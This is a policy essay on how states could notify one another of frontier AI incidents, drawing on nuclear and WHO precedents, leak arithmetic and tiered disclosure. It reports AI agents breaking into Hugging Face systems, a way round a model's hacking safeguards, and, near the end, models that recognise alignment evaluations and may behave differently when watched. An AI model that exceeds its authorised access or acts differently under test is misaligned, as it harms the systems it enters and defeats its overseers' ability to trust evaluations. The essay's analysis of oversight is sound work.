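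Most of this would transfer easily to AI. A first notice could give the company, the model, the time of the incident, the suspected cause and the network addresses the agent was using. In place of the weather forecast, it could list widely used software that might let the agent spread further. Later updates would report which systems the agent had entered and whether the company had stopped it.

A relay would also have solved the main problem with notifying affected states after the Hugging Face break-in, which was that nobody could list them. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. If it had told the US government immediately, and a convention like this one had existed, the United States could have sent one notice to an agency that day. Every government would then have known where the attack came from while OpenAI was still tracing the owners of the other accounts.

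The nuclear convention covers only accidents, so it gives nobody advance notice of a new reactor, and it lets the state responsible for an accident decide whether the release is serious enough to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. France's nuclear safety institute estimated that the material had come from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that its plant in the region was responsible. The IAEA could share measurements, but it had no accident notice to relay.

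### The IAEA as an inspector

The IAEA also carries out inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agree to let it check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with each plant's records, measure and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. If they find a breach, the IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

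The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection work includes a form of prior notification. Since 1992 the Agency has asked governments for design information on a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. This information goes to the inspectors, not to neighbouring states, and is meant to help them plan inspections, not to help anyone prepare for an accident.

The two functions would therefore suit different AI notices. A relay is useful after an incident, when many governments need a few facts quickly. An inspectorate is useful before training or release, when a small number of specialists may need to examine a developer's plans in detail. Either could exist without the other.

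An AI inspectorate would fail if states copied the exemptions in nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and these states choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. With the same exemptions, an AI inspectorate would concentrate on countries that share the remaining 10 per cent.

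### Three proposals for an agency

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. Companies would still deal with their national regulator, and the organisation would check whether the regulator met international standards. The idea comes partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

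Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI proposes an International AI Agency combined with an agreement on chips. National regulators would receive companies' risk assessments and reports on how data centres were used. The agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. States without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. Its draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would track AI chips and verify what they were used for.

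| Proposal | Content of reports | Sender | Recipient | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | How a state regulates civilian AI and enforces its rules | Governments | International AI Organization | Other states can refuse imports that depend on AI from an uncertified state, and refuse to sell it chips |
| Belfield | Risk assessments and data-centre use; quality of national regulation | Companies, then governments | National regulators, then an International AI Agency | Uncertified states cannot import advanced chips |
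| Scher and colleagues | Location and use of chips; size of training runs | Members of the coalition and their companies | The coalition's verification body | Training above the limit is illegal |

All three would mainly regulate what happens before an AI model reaches the public, rather than provide urgent warnings. But either certification scheme could easily include a warning system. A state that failed to send incident notices to the agency would lose its certificate, so the duty to notify would have much more force than it does under the 1986 convention.

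The proposals would treat the invented case very differently. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the organisation would check whether State A supervised the company properly and State B supervised the data centre, but the model would not need a certificate. Under Belfield's plan, State B could not have imported the chips without a certified regulator, so if it had none, the company would have had to train the model elsewhere. Under the draft treaty, the training run would probably be illegal, because the proposed ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

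#### What has changed since

When Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023, countries had very little law on frontier AI for an international body to certify. The EU and three US states now have such laws, but the US federal system is still voluntary. An honest certifier might have to approve the EU and fail the United States, the country with the most important developers. It could perhaps certify California alone, but a state government has no control over American exports or foreign policy.

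Belfield's plan depends on chips being hard to obtain. The Panel's July report confirms that a few countries control critical parts of the supply chain, so a refusal to sell would hurt most states. It would hurt China less, because China has the second-largest share of AI computing power and makes some of its own chips. The politics have also become more difficult. When the United States proposed the incident channel to China in September 2026, it left out export controls. The United States may not want to give an international agency control of one of its main bargaining tools.

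MIRI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist. The United States and China have since agreed to exchange incident alerts and set "minimum guardrails", which makes a joint institution slightly easier to imagine, but they do not appear to have announced any limit on training. Better training methods also let developers get more from the same computing power, so the coalition would have to keep lowering its computing threshold. In 2026 the Finnish president called for an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This avoids the problem because the threshold would be based on what the model can do, but somebody would have to test the model before the institution could act.

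### The case against the nuclear model

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear weapons and AI are different kinds of policy problem. Scientists could explain from the start what a nuclear bomb would do, but the extreme dangers that people attributed to AI were speculative and loosely defined. Uranium and plutonium are also physical materials that inspectors can measure and trace, while software is much easier to copy and hide.

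Hausenloy and Dennis credit the IAEA with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 developed nuclear power, but they doubt that an AI version could work soon. In 2023 there were no agreed standards for inspectors to apply, and only a few dozen leading experts were testing models. The IAEA's research projects take at least a year or two to produce results, by which time AI would have moved on. The Agency deals with governments, whereas private companies build most frontier models. The United States would also probably prefer its own regulators to foreign ones.

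Supporters of an agency have a good answer to the point about physical material, which is that frontier training needs many thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. These chips are expensive and made by few companies. The answer is weaker after training, because the finished model fits on portable storage and can run on far fewer chips in another country. Counting chips can therefore help an agency learn about a training run, but it is a poor way to track a stolen model.

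Some of the other objections are weaker now. More people can test models than in 2023, and the Network has started to agree on methods. The summer's break-ins also made loss of control less speculative, although they fell far short of the catastrophes that Afina and Lewis had in mind. Trager and colleagues propose certifying states and leaving companies to national regulators. This addresses the objection about companies, but it would not make the United States more willing to accept an international body.

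Most of these criticisms apply to inspection and only weakly to a relay. An agency does not need to measure software or employ dozens of model testers to forward a message from one government to 190 others. Governments would not need years to negotiate a relay either. The nuclear convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after Chernobyl. But Chernobyl gave governments an unusually strong reason to agree, and the events of the summer of 2026 had no comparable effect.

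The comparison is also weak for relays, because governments and companies would find it easier to hide an AI incident than a nuclear one. Fallout from a serious reactor accident drifts over other countries, which can measure it and often estimate where it came from. A government that hides such an accident is likely to be found out, so it has a reason to report it early. An AI agent can attack from rented servers in a third country and leave its victims with little idea of who built it. A relay for AI incidents would therefore depend more on the honesty of governments and companies.

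### Why a notice may need checking

A 2025 brief on verifying frontier AI by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board deals with how one party can confirm another's claims about its AI systems. If the United States told China that an attack on a Chinese electricity company came from a private company's failed test, China would want evidence that the explanation was not a cover story. A notice can also be wrong without anyone lying. OpenAI did not know about its agents' break-in for several days, so if it had reported honestly on 17 July, it would have said that nothing had happened.

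Before training, the easiest claim to check is the amount of computing power. The total is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and they achieve 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The total is:

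10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

This is just over the EU's threshold. A company that reported half as much would have to explain what the chips had been doing for the other 15 days. An inspector could compare its answer with delivery records for the chips, the data centre's electricity use and logs from the machines.

The company might truthfully reply that the chips had spent that time answering customers' questions. Data centres use the same chips to train models and to run them, so an inspector who can only count chips cannot tell which they were used for. Even with a correct total, the inspector would know little about what the model could do. Somebody has to test a model to check a claim that it cannot help anyone make a pathogen.

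After an incident, the claims that need checking are that the company has stopped the agent and has found every system it entered. The Hugging Face case needed such checks even without a treaty. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, and the EU's AI Office, dissatisfied with what OpenAI had volunteered, formally requested more information. An international agency could do the same for countries that lack the EU's power over the company.

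Checking must not hold up the first alert. An agency could forward a notice at once, labelled as unconfirmed, and send a correction later if necessary. Before a model is released, the agency usually has time to check first. To do that, it would need the right to enter data centres and question staff, and governments will be much slower to grant that right than to join a system that only forwards notices.

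### Who would have to ratify an agency

The UN Panel needed no ratification, because the General Assembly created it by resolution. The Assembly could set up a voluntary register of AI incidents in the same way. But it would take a treaty to oblige states to use the register or to give inspectors a right to enter a data centre.

A treaty for a relay could start with only a few states. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986), Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave their definitive signatures on the day the nuclear convention opened, and three states were enough to bring it into force. The United States ratified it two years later. The convention now has 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Euratom and three UN agencies are also parties, which sets a precedent for letting international organisations join.

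An AI relay without the United States and China would receive few notices from states of origin, since companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. But American companies that sell in Europe must report serious incidents to the EU, which could pass on the warnings if it joined the relay and EU confidentiality rules allowed it. OpenAI's report to the EU on the Hugging Face break-in could have reached other governments this way, even if the US government had sent nothing.

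An inspectorate would need much wider consent from the start. Inspectors could not enter a data centre in the United States or China unless that country's government had agreed. In the invented case, State B would also have to ratify, because the computers are on its territory. An agency that used access to chips as leverage would also need the agreement of the countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them, because otherwise a state without a certificate could buy elsewhere.

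The IAEA's statute could enter into force only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A new AI agency's statute could similarly require ratification by both the United States and China. This would prevent the agency from starting without the states it most needed to inspect, but it would also let either of them block it by not ratifying.

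In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, possibly including a simple exchange of incident notices. Inspecting private data centres would almost certainly require new legislation. Neither the United States nor China initially signed the Finnish president's appeal merely to explore a new institution. A relay that starts with the EU and a few other willing members is therefore a more realistic first step than an inspectorate, provided that the United States and China can join later without reopening the treaty.

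## Which recipients can keep the information confidential

Companies and governments will not tell a recipient much if they expect the information to leak, whether the recipient is a neighbouring state or a new agency. Any agreement on notification therefore has to settle who may read a notice and what happens if a reader passes it on.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

In the invented case, competitors would search a full notice for trade secrets, such as how the company trained the model and how much computing power it used. Thieves would look for security details, such as where the company keeps the weights and who has access to them. Criminals would want to know about dangerous capabilities, above all any unfixed software flaws the model has found. A rival state would want all of this, and also State A's strategic plans, such as when it expects its next model and whether its armed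 forces will use it.

Whether a recipient can be trusted with information depends on the kind of information. Bolivia has no frontier AI company that could profit from a description of training methods, but its government's networks might be easy for foreign spies to enter. The Chinese government could probably protect a file from criminals, but an American company would want to keep the file from that government too.

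The contents of a notice also depend on when it is sent. A notice before training consists mostly of trade secrets and plans, whereas a warning after an incident doesn't have to include either.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that every recipient has the same probability p of leaking a notice, and that one recipient's leak has no connection with another's. Each recipient keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

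1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients (the size of the Network) and about 86 per cent with 193 (the membership of the UN). It passes 50 per cent at 69 recipients. The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody has measured the real chance for AI notices.

How reliably recipients keep information confidential matters as much as how many there are. If each recipient had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking, telling 193 governments would carry an 18 per cent chance of a leak. Telling ten careless recipients, each with a 5 per cent chance of leaking, would carry a 40 per cent chance.

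The risk of a leak also grows with the length of time recipients must keep the information secret. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a notice each month, a notice that ten recipients must keep secret for ten months has a 63 per cent chance of leaking. If the company sends it two weeks before release, the chance is about 5 per cent.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Some recipients are more careful than others, and a single careless one can account for nearly all the risk of a leak. If nine institutes each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking and a tenth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leaks is about 21 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent without the tenth.

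Counting the organisations that receive information can also understate the risk of a leak, because individual people leak it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that David Lindner, a security executive, thought thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

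The details only partly support Lindner. One of the intruders reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was. If so, the weakness was on Anthropic's side, and a shorter list of recipients might not have helped. The calculation should also include the sender and its suppliers.

Leaks are also correlated. If ten institutes read their notices on one shared platform, a single stolen password could expose every notice. In the extreme case, all ten leak together or not at all. The chance of a leak is then only 1 per cent, but the thief gets everything on the platform.

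An international agency employs people from many countries and answers to a board of governments, so a notice to it may reach more than one recipient. The IAEA's Board of Governors, for example, has 35 members. If the agency and every board member receive the same notice, there are 36 recipients, and the chance of a leak at the invented rate is about 30 per cent.

Microsoft's experience gives a rough idea of how often recipients leak in practice. The company tells roughly 100 security firms about flaws in its products up to five days before it tells the public, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). In 2012 it expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech, for disclosing code that exploited a flaw. In July 2025, after hackers had used flaws in its SharePoint software to compromise more than 400 systems, Microsoft investigated whether another partner had leaked its warning. The programme therefore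 had one established leak and one suspected leak in its first 17 years. If there were always 100 partners, the rate would be about 0.1 per cent per partner per year.

That is well below 1 per cent, but it leaves out any leaks Microsoft never discovered. Governments also attract more determined spies than most security firms do. If Microsoft's suspicion was right, a single leak helped attackers get into hundreds of systems.

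### Withholding under draft article 14

The state of origin can protect a secret most simply by withholding it, which Article 14 of the draft articles allows for national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property. But the International Law Commission intended this as a narrow exception, and the state must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. In the invented case, State A could leave out the training methods and the unfixed flaws, but it should still disclose that hospital software is at risk.

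The state of origin decides for itself what is vital, and its law normally determines what counts as an industrial secret. Companies have an incentive to claim too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secret claims among the obstacles to enforcing the EU's AI Act.

US nuclear rules offer a partial remedy. A company that asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect sensitive information in its dealings with the IAEA must identify the document or passage and give its full reasons. The regulator then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. An AI agreement could require the same for every passage a company wants to remove.

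The draft articles do much less to protect information after it arrives. They impose no general duty of secrecy on the notified state. According to the commentary on article 13, that state is expected, before replying, to inform those of its people who are likely to be affected. A company whose government sent a notice on these terms would have to assume that the contents might become public.

### How the IAEA and WHO handle secrets

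The standard text of the IAEA's inspection agreements, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the Agency to protect the information it receives. The Agency may not publish what it learns or give it to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for its board and for staff who need it for their work. It may publish summaries of a state's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. It may ask only for the information it needs, and a state can object to particular inspectors.

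These rules suit inspection data, which other governments seldom need in a hurry. Outbreaks of disease are different, because a government that hears too late cannot protect its people. Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005), a state has 24 hours after assessing a possible international emergency to notify the organisation. Article 11 requires WHO to send all participating governments, "in confidence", the information they need in order to respond. But unless the reporting state agrees otherwise, WHO may not make its notification generally available to other governments until at least one of these conditions is met:

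- WHO has determined that the event is an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination is spreading internationally.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls.

WHO must consult the reporting state before it releases the information, but does not need its consent. If the state refuses WHO's offer to help assess the danger, and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. WHO can also use reports from other sources, and if it asks the state to verify them, the state must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

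The IAEA's approach would suit an inspectorate that examines models before release, while WHO's would work better for a body that relays reports after an incident. That body could hold a company's first report in confidence while the state of origin tried to stop an agent, then release the report once the agent entered another country's systems or the state of origin lost control. The holding period would have to be very short, since an agent can cross a border in seconds.

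EU law already separates warnings from confidential files to some extent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* shows that the AI Act's main confidentiality duties do not affect the authorities' rights or obligations to issue warnings, including across borders. The EU could arguably send Bolivia a bare warning, then, without the confidentiality agreement Bolivia would need to see the company's report.

### Leaks and silence at the IAEA

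Strict rules have not kept the IAEA's reports secret. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran for its board and the UN Security Council, is dated 4 June 2026. The same day, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog raises proliferation fears over Iran sites* (2026) described the contents of a confidential IAEA report on Iran.

Iran had complained about such leaks for years. In a letter published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), it objected that the media often obtained reports before their official release. It blamed the website the Agency uses to distribute them, which it said had more than 1,000 users, including former staff of countries' missions. Iran had an interest in discrediting the Agency, but the AFP story suggests this part of the complaint was fair.

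Iran also asked for a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality, like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The outline in Acts Online's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has a separate part on handling breaches and alleged breaches. An AI agency would need such a procedure from the start, because a company that suspects a leak could otherwise complain only to the agency that may have caused it.

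In 2025 the IAEA in turn accused Iran, telling its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the Agency's highly confidential documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that Iran called the charge slanderous and said the Agency had given no proof. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that the documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if a developer or its government learned in advance which tests the inspectors would run.

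Confidentiality also did not persuade Iran to report everything. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which the Agency linked to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Better secrecy could encourage a company worried about its competitors to submit more notices, but it would do little to change the behaviour of a government hiding a programme.

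Reporting also carries a security risk. In 2005 Iran asked the Agency to consider the threat of armed attacks on its nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed some of those sites in June 2025. It is not publicly known whether leaked Agency information helped them, but a government asked to list its largest data centres would consider whether a leak could help an attacker.

States that want secrecy have complained about the International Atomic Energy Agency, but some outsiders complain that it is too secretive. McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that even the Agency's transparency policy stayed secret for 19 years.

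### Tiered notices, reading rooms and anonymous reports

A sender can reduce these risks by giving different recipients different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early design of this kind for reports from frontier AI developers to governments, other developers and independent experts. Much of it would transfer to notices between states, although it was not designed for them.

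Under an approach called differential disclosure, only governments learn how a company develops its models, including its training methods and upcoming training runs. A developer might also tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability. Independent experts receive information on risks, incidents and safety measures, and other developers receive it only if they contribute their own. An incident report would describe the dangerous use of a model but omit the model's architecture, data and computing power.

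Kolt and colleagues also list four qualities to look for in a government recipient: information security, technical competence, the capacity to act and independence. Their order is sensible, because a recipient that leaks information can do harm even if it is competent.

Their tiers protect trade secrets better than they protect the public from misuse. In their examples, the list of cloud providers and data centre locations goes only to governments, whereas evidence that a model can develop malware or help make a pathogen also goes to other developers and outside experts, though the experts must have very good security. But for notices between states, the tightest restrictions should apply to instructions that would help someone cause mass harm, even if a competitor would have no use for them.

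#### Three levels of detail

An international scheme could use three levels:

- **Warning.** This is the short notice described earlier for all states, with protective steps, a date and a contact. The sender should write it on the assumption that it will leak.
- **Restricted notice.** This adds what a ministry or network operator needs in order to respond, such as the product at risk and the network addresses an agent is using. Recipients may pass it only to people who have to act on it.
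- **Technical file.** This contains test results, methods and evidence about unfixed flaws. A few named specialists may read it but not take a copy.

The specialists could read the technical file in a secure reading room. The IAEA's standard agreement has a similar arrangement. If a state regards a facility's design information as particularly sensitive, the Agency must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state need not send a copy, but it must keep the information readily available for further examination. For AI, a Japanese specialist might visit the American institute, read a test report on a computer with no network connection, and take home only notes that both sides had approved.

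Reading rooms stop visitors from copying files in bulk, but not from remembering what they read. A specialist will not memorise a thousand pages of test logs, but will easily remember the size of a training run or the name of a vulnerable program. The host could also change the file between visits. Visitors could detect this if they were given a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The code would not disclose the contents. Reading rooms are also useless in the first hours of an attack, because visitors have to travel to them.

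Kolt and colleagues would use anonymous reports mainly for other developers and outside experts, and would give the developer's name to governments with reliable security. They acknowledge that readers might guess the developer from its tests. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because only a few companies make the most capable models, and a report that names the country leaves even fewer candidates. Anonymity works better for collections of old cases than for a single new one.

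#### What governments and companies have adopted

No government or international body appears to have adopted this whole design. Parts of it exist in domestic law, such as California's need-to-know rule for companies' risk summaries and the EU's protection of developers' filings. The AI channel between the United States and China has no published confidentiality rules, and Singapore's pilot for sharing incident reports is still a proposal.

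Microsoft has gone furthest in limiting what it shares with recipients that may be unable to keep it confidential. After the SharePoint attacks, it cut back the advance warnings it gives firms in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those firms, including the Chinese ones, now receive general written descriptions instead of code that demonstrates the flaw, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). A scheme for sharing information about frontier AI should apply the same test, because a recipient cannot keep a promise of secrecy if its own law requires it to pass the information on.

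### What each recipient could receive

| Recipient | Before training or release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| State likely to be affected | Warning before release; restricted notice if it has agreed to confidentiality rules | Restricted notice about its own systems |
| Rival state, through a direct channel | At most a warning shortly before release | Restricted notice about the attack, including who is responsible |
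| Every state | Warning shortly before release | Warning |
| Full member of the Network | Restricted notice; technical file in a reading room | Restricted notice, then the technical file |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing confidential | Anonymised cases, months later |
| Relay agency | Warning to forward | Warning to forward; restricted notices for named states |
| Inspectorate | Technical file, on the developer's premises | Technical file, on the developer's premises |

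The Network's members have yet to show that they can protect secrets about an unreleased model, so they should receive restricted notices at first, and only members that have passed a security review should have access to the reading room. A state likely to be affected may have weaker security than the Network's members, but it has a stronger claim to information about its own hospitals. These are starting points, and a particular government might deserve more or less access.

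No foreign recipient in the table, except an inspectorate with a treaty right to check training runs, would receive a technical file before training, when there are no test results to put in it. Even the inspectors might need to know only how much computing power a run uses.

### When secrecy defeats the purpose

A notice about a danger is useless to a health ministry that is not allowed to tell its hospitals. Every restricted notice therefore needs a part that the recipient can pass on immediately. If the ministry has 300 hospitals, that part will reach thousands of people and will probably leak, so it should contain no more information than the warning for all states.

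Withholding the source of an attack can be equally harmful. Telling Beijing only that an unnamed American organisation has had an unspecified accident could make Chinese officials more suspicious, because they could not check the claim. Being named may embarrass the company, but it would not reveal an industrial secret.

Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. Before a fix exists, describing a flaw mostly helps attackers, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026. Once criminals are exploiting a flaw, they already know about it, but their next victims do not. Each restriction should end on a fixed date, or earlier if the software's maker releases a fix or attacks begin. A sender that wants to extend it should have to explain what harm an earlier release would cause.

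## Which recipients can assess what they receive

To assess a notice, a government needs people who understand AI testing, access to the model, computing power for its own tests, and the authority to make the developer answer questions. No foreign recipient can count on having all four, even if it can keep the notice secret.

### Staff and budgets

Britain has the largest known team outside the companies. According to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that houses AISI, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. It also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

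Figures for other bodies are older and measure different things. In 2025 the European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office enforces a law as well as testing models. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the American institute, and Canada gave its new institute C$50 million for five years. These numbers support only a rough ranking, with Britain well ahead of the smaller institutes.

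The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, roughly 25 times as many as AISI's technical team, though many of them do not work on inspections. A new AI inspectorate even a tenth that size would have to compete with AI companies for testers. Some members of the UN Panel could interpret a test report, but the Panel has no mandate or dedicated funding to run tests.

### Access and computing power

Experts who have only a document can check its reasoning but not its facts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR, using only the report itself, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts and the conclusions did not change. A foreign ministry that received only a notice would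 face the same limit without METR's experience.

Computing power matters because a low-budget test can make a model look safer than it is. AISI gave this warning in July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model breaks into a hospital network once in every 100 attempts. A tester with the computing power for ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while one with enough for 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. The first tester would probably report, honestly, that the model had failed, even though a criminal gang could keep trying.

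Time is also short. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time to study a model before release. If a notice arrives two weeks before the release date, even a well-staffed institute may have to choose which dangers to test for.

### Authority to ask questions

AISI sees models because developers have agreed to show them, whereas the EU's AI Office has legal powers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the Office can demand information and evaluate models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, and can bring in independent experts. But developers hesitate to open their models to the Office because it is a regulator.

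The EU's legal powers did not give it an early look at Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that European authorities had very little insight into the preview version that Anthropic shared with selected companies in April. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the company might want only the best outside testers and as little risk of a leak as possible. He said that AISI had a track record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

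| Recipient | People | Access to the model | Computing power | Authority over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most individual states | Few or none | None by right | Little | Only if the developer does business there |
| United States and China, through a direct channel | Many | Mainly their own companies' models | Most of the world's supply | Over their own companies |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | By agreement | Enough for regular tests before release | Depends on the developer's cooperation |
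| EU AI Office | Some, plus outside experts | Can demand it, but had little in spring 2026 | Public supercomputers, shared with other users | Strong for models sold in the EU |
| UN Panel | 40 part-time experts | None | None for testing | None |
| Relay agency | Duty officers | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed to forward a notice |
| Inspectorate | Would have to recruit them | Would need a treaty right | Its own or the developer's | Would need a treaty right |

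### The restrictions on Mythos 5

A foreign recipient can lose access quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the terms. Officials had apparently learned of a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

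The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

The ban did not exempt allies. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it explicitly included their nationals, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said that it also shut out foreign AI safety institutes. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards only weeks before. There is no public record of whether AISI kept any access to the two models during the ban.

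Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to join the organisations testing Mythos. A month later, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

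The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Foreign employees of the approved organisations could use it, but no foreign organisation was approved. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 was publicly available worldwide again the next day, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

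The ban lasted less than three weeks, and its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But a legal challenge would not help an institute during an emergency, because Anthropic complied the same day and courts take much longer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation.

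The order restricted the use of the models, so Anthropic could presumably still have sent London a written warning, but London could not have tested its accuracy. A notification agreement should therefore include a standing licence for named foreign testers, issued before any crisis. If the state of origin withdraws the licence, it should have to tell every recipient that nobody outside its territory can now check its notices.

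### Models that suspect a test

Models can suspect that they are being tested, a problem that more staff and better access would not solve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 also reported the finding in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

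A model may behave well in such a test because it is well behaved or because it suspects someone is watching. Suppose a tester runs 500 trials and the model raises the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of them, leaving 20 in which it doesn't. If the model would misbehave 5 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 trials will show no misbehaviour. Those 20 may also be unusual, for example because their scenarios were more realistic than the others.

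A model can consider that it is being tested, decide that it probably isn't, and act the same way regardless, so the finding does not prove that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour for the test. Anthropic's own audit looked for narrower evidence, signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The recipient of a notice would most want to know whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates either.

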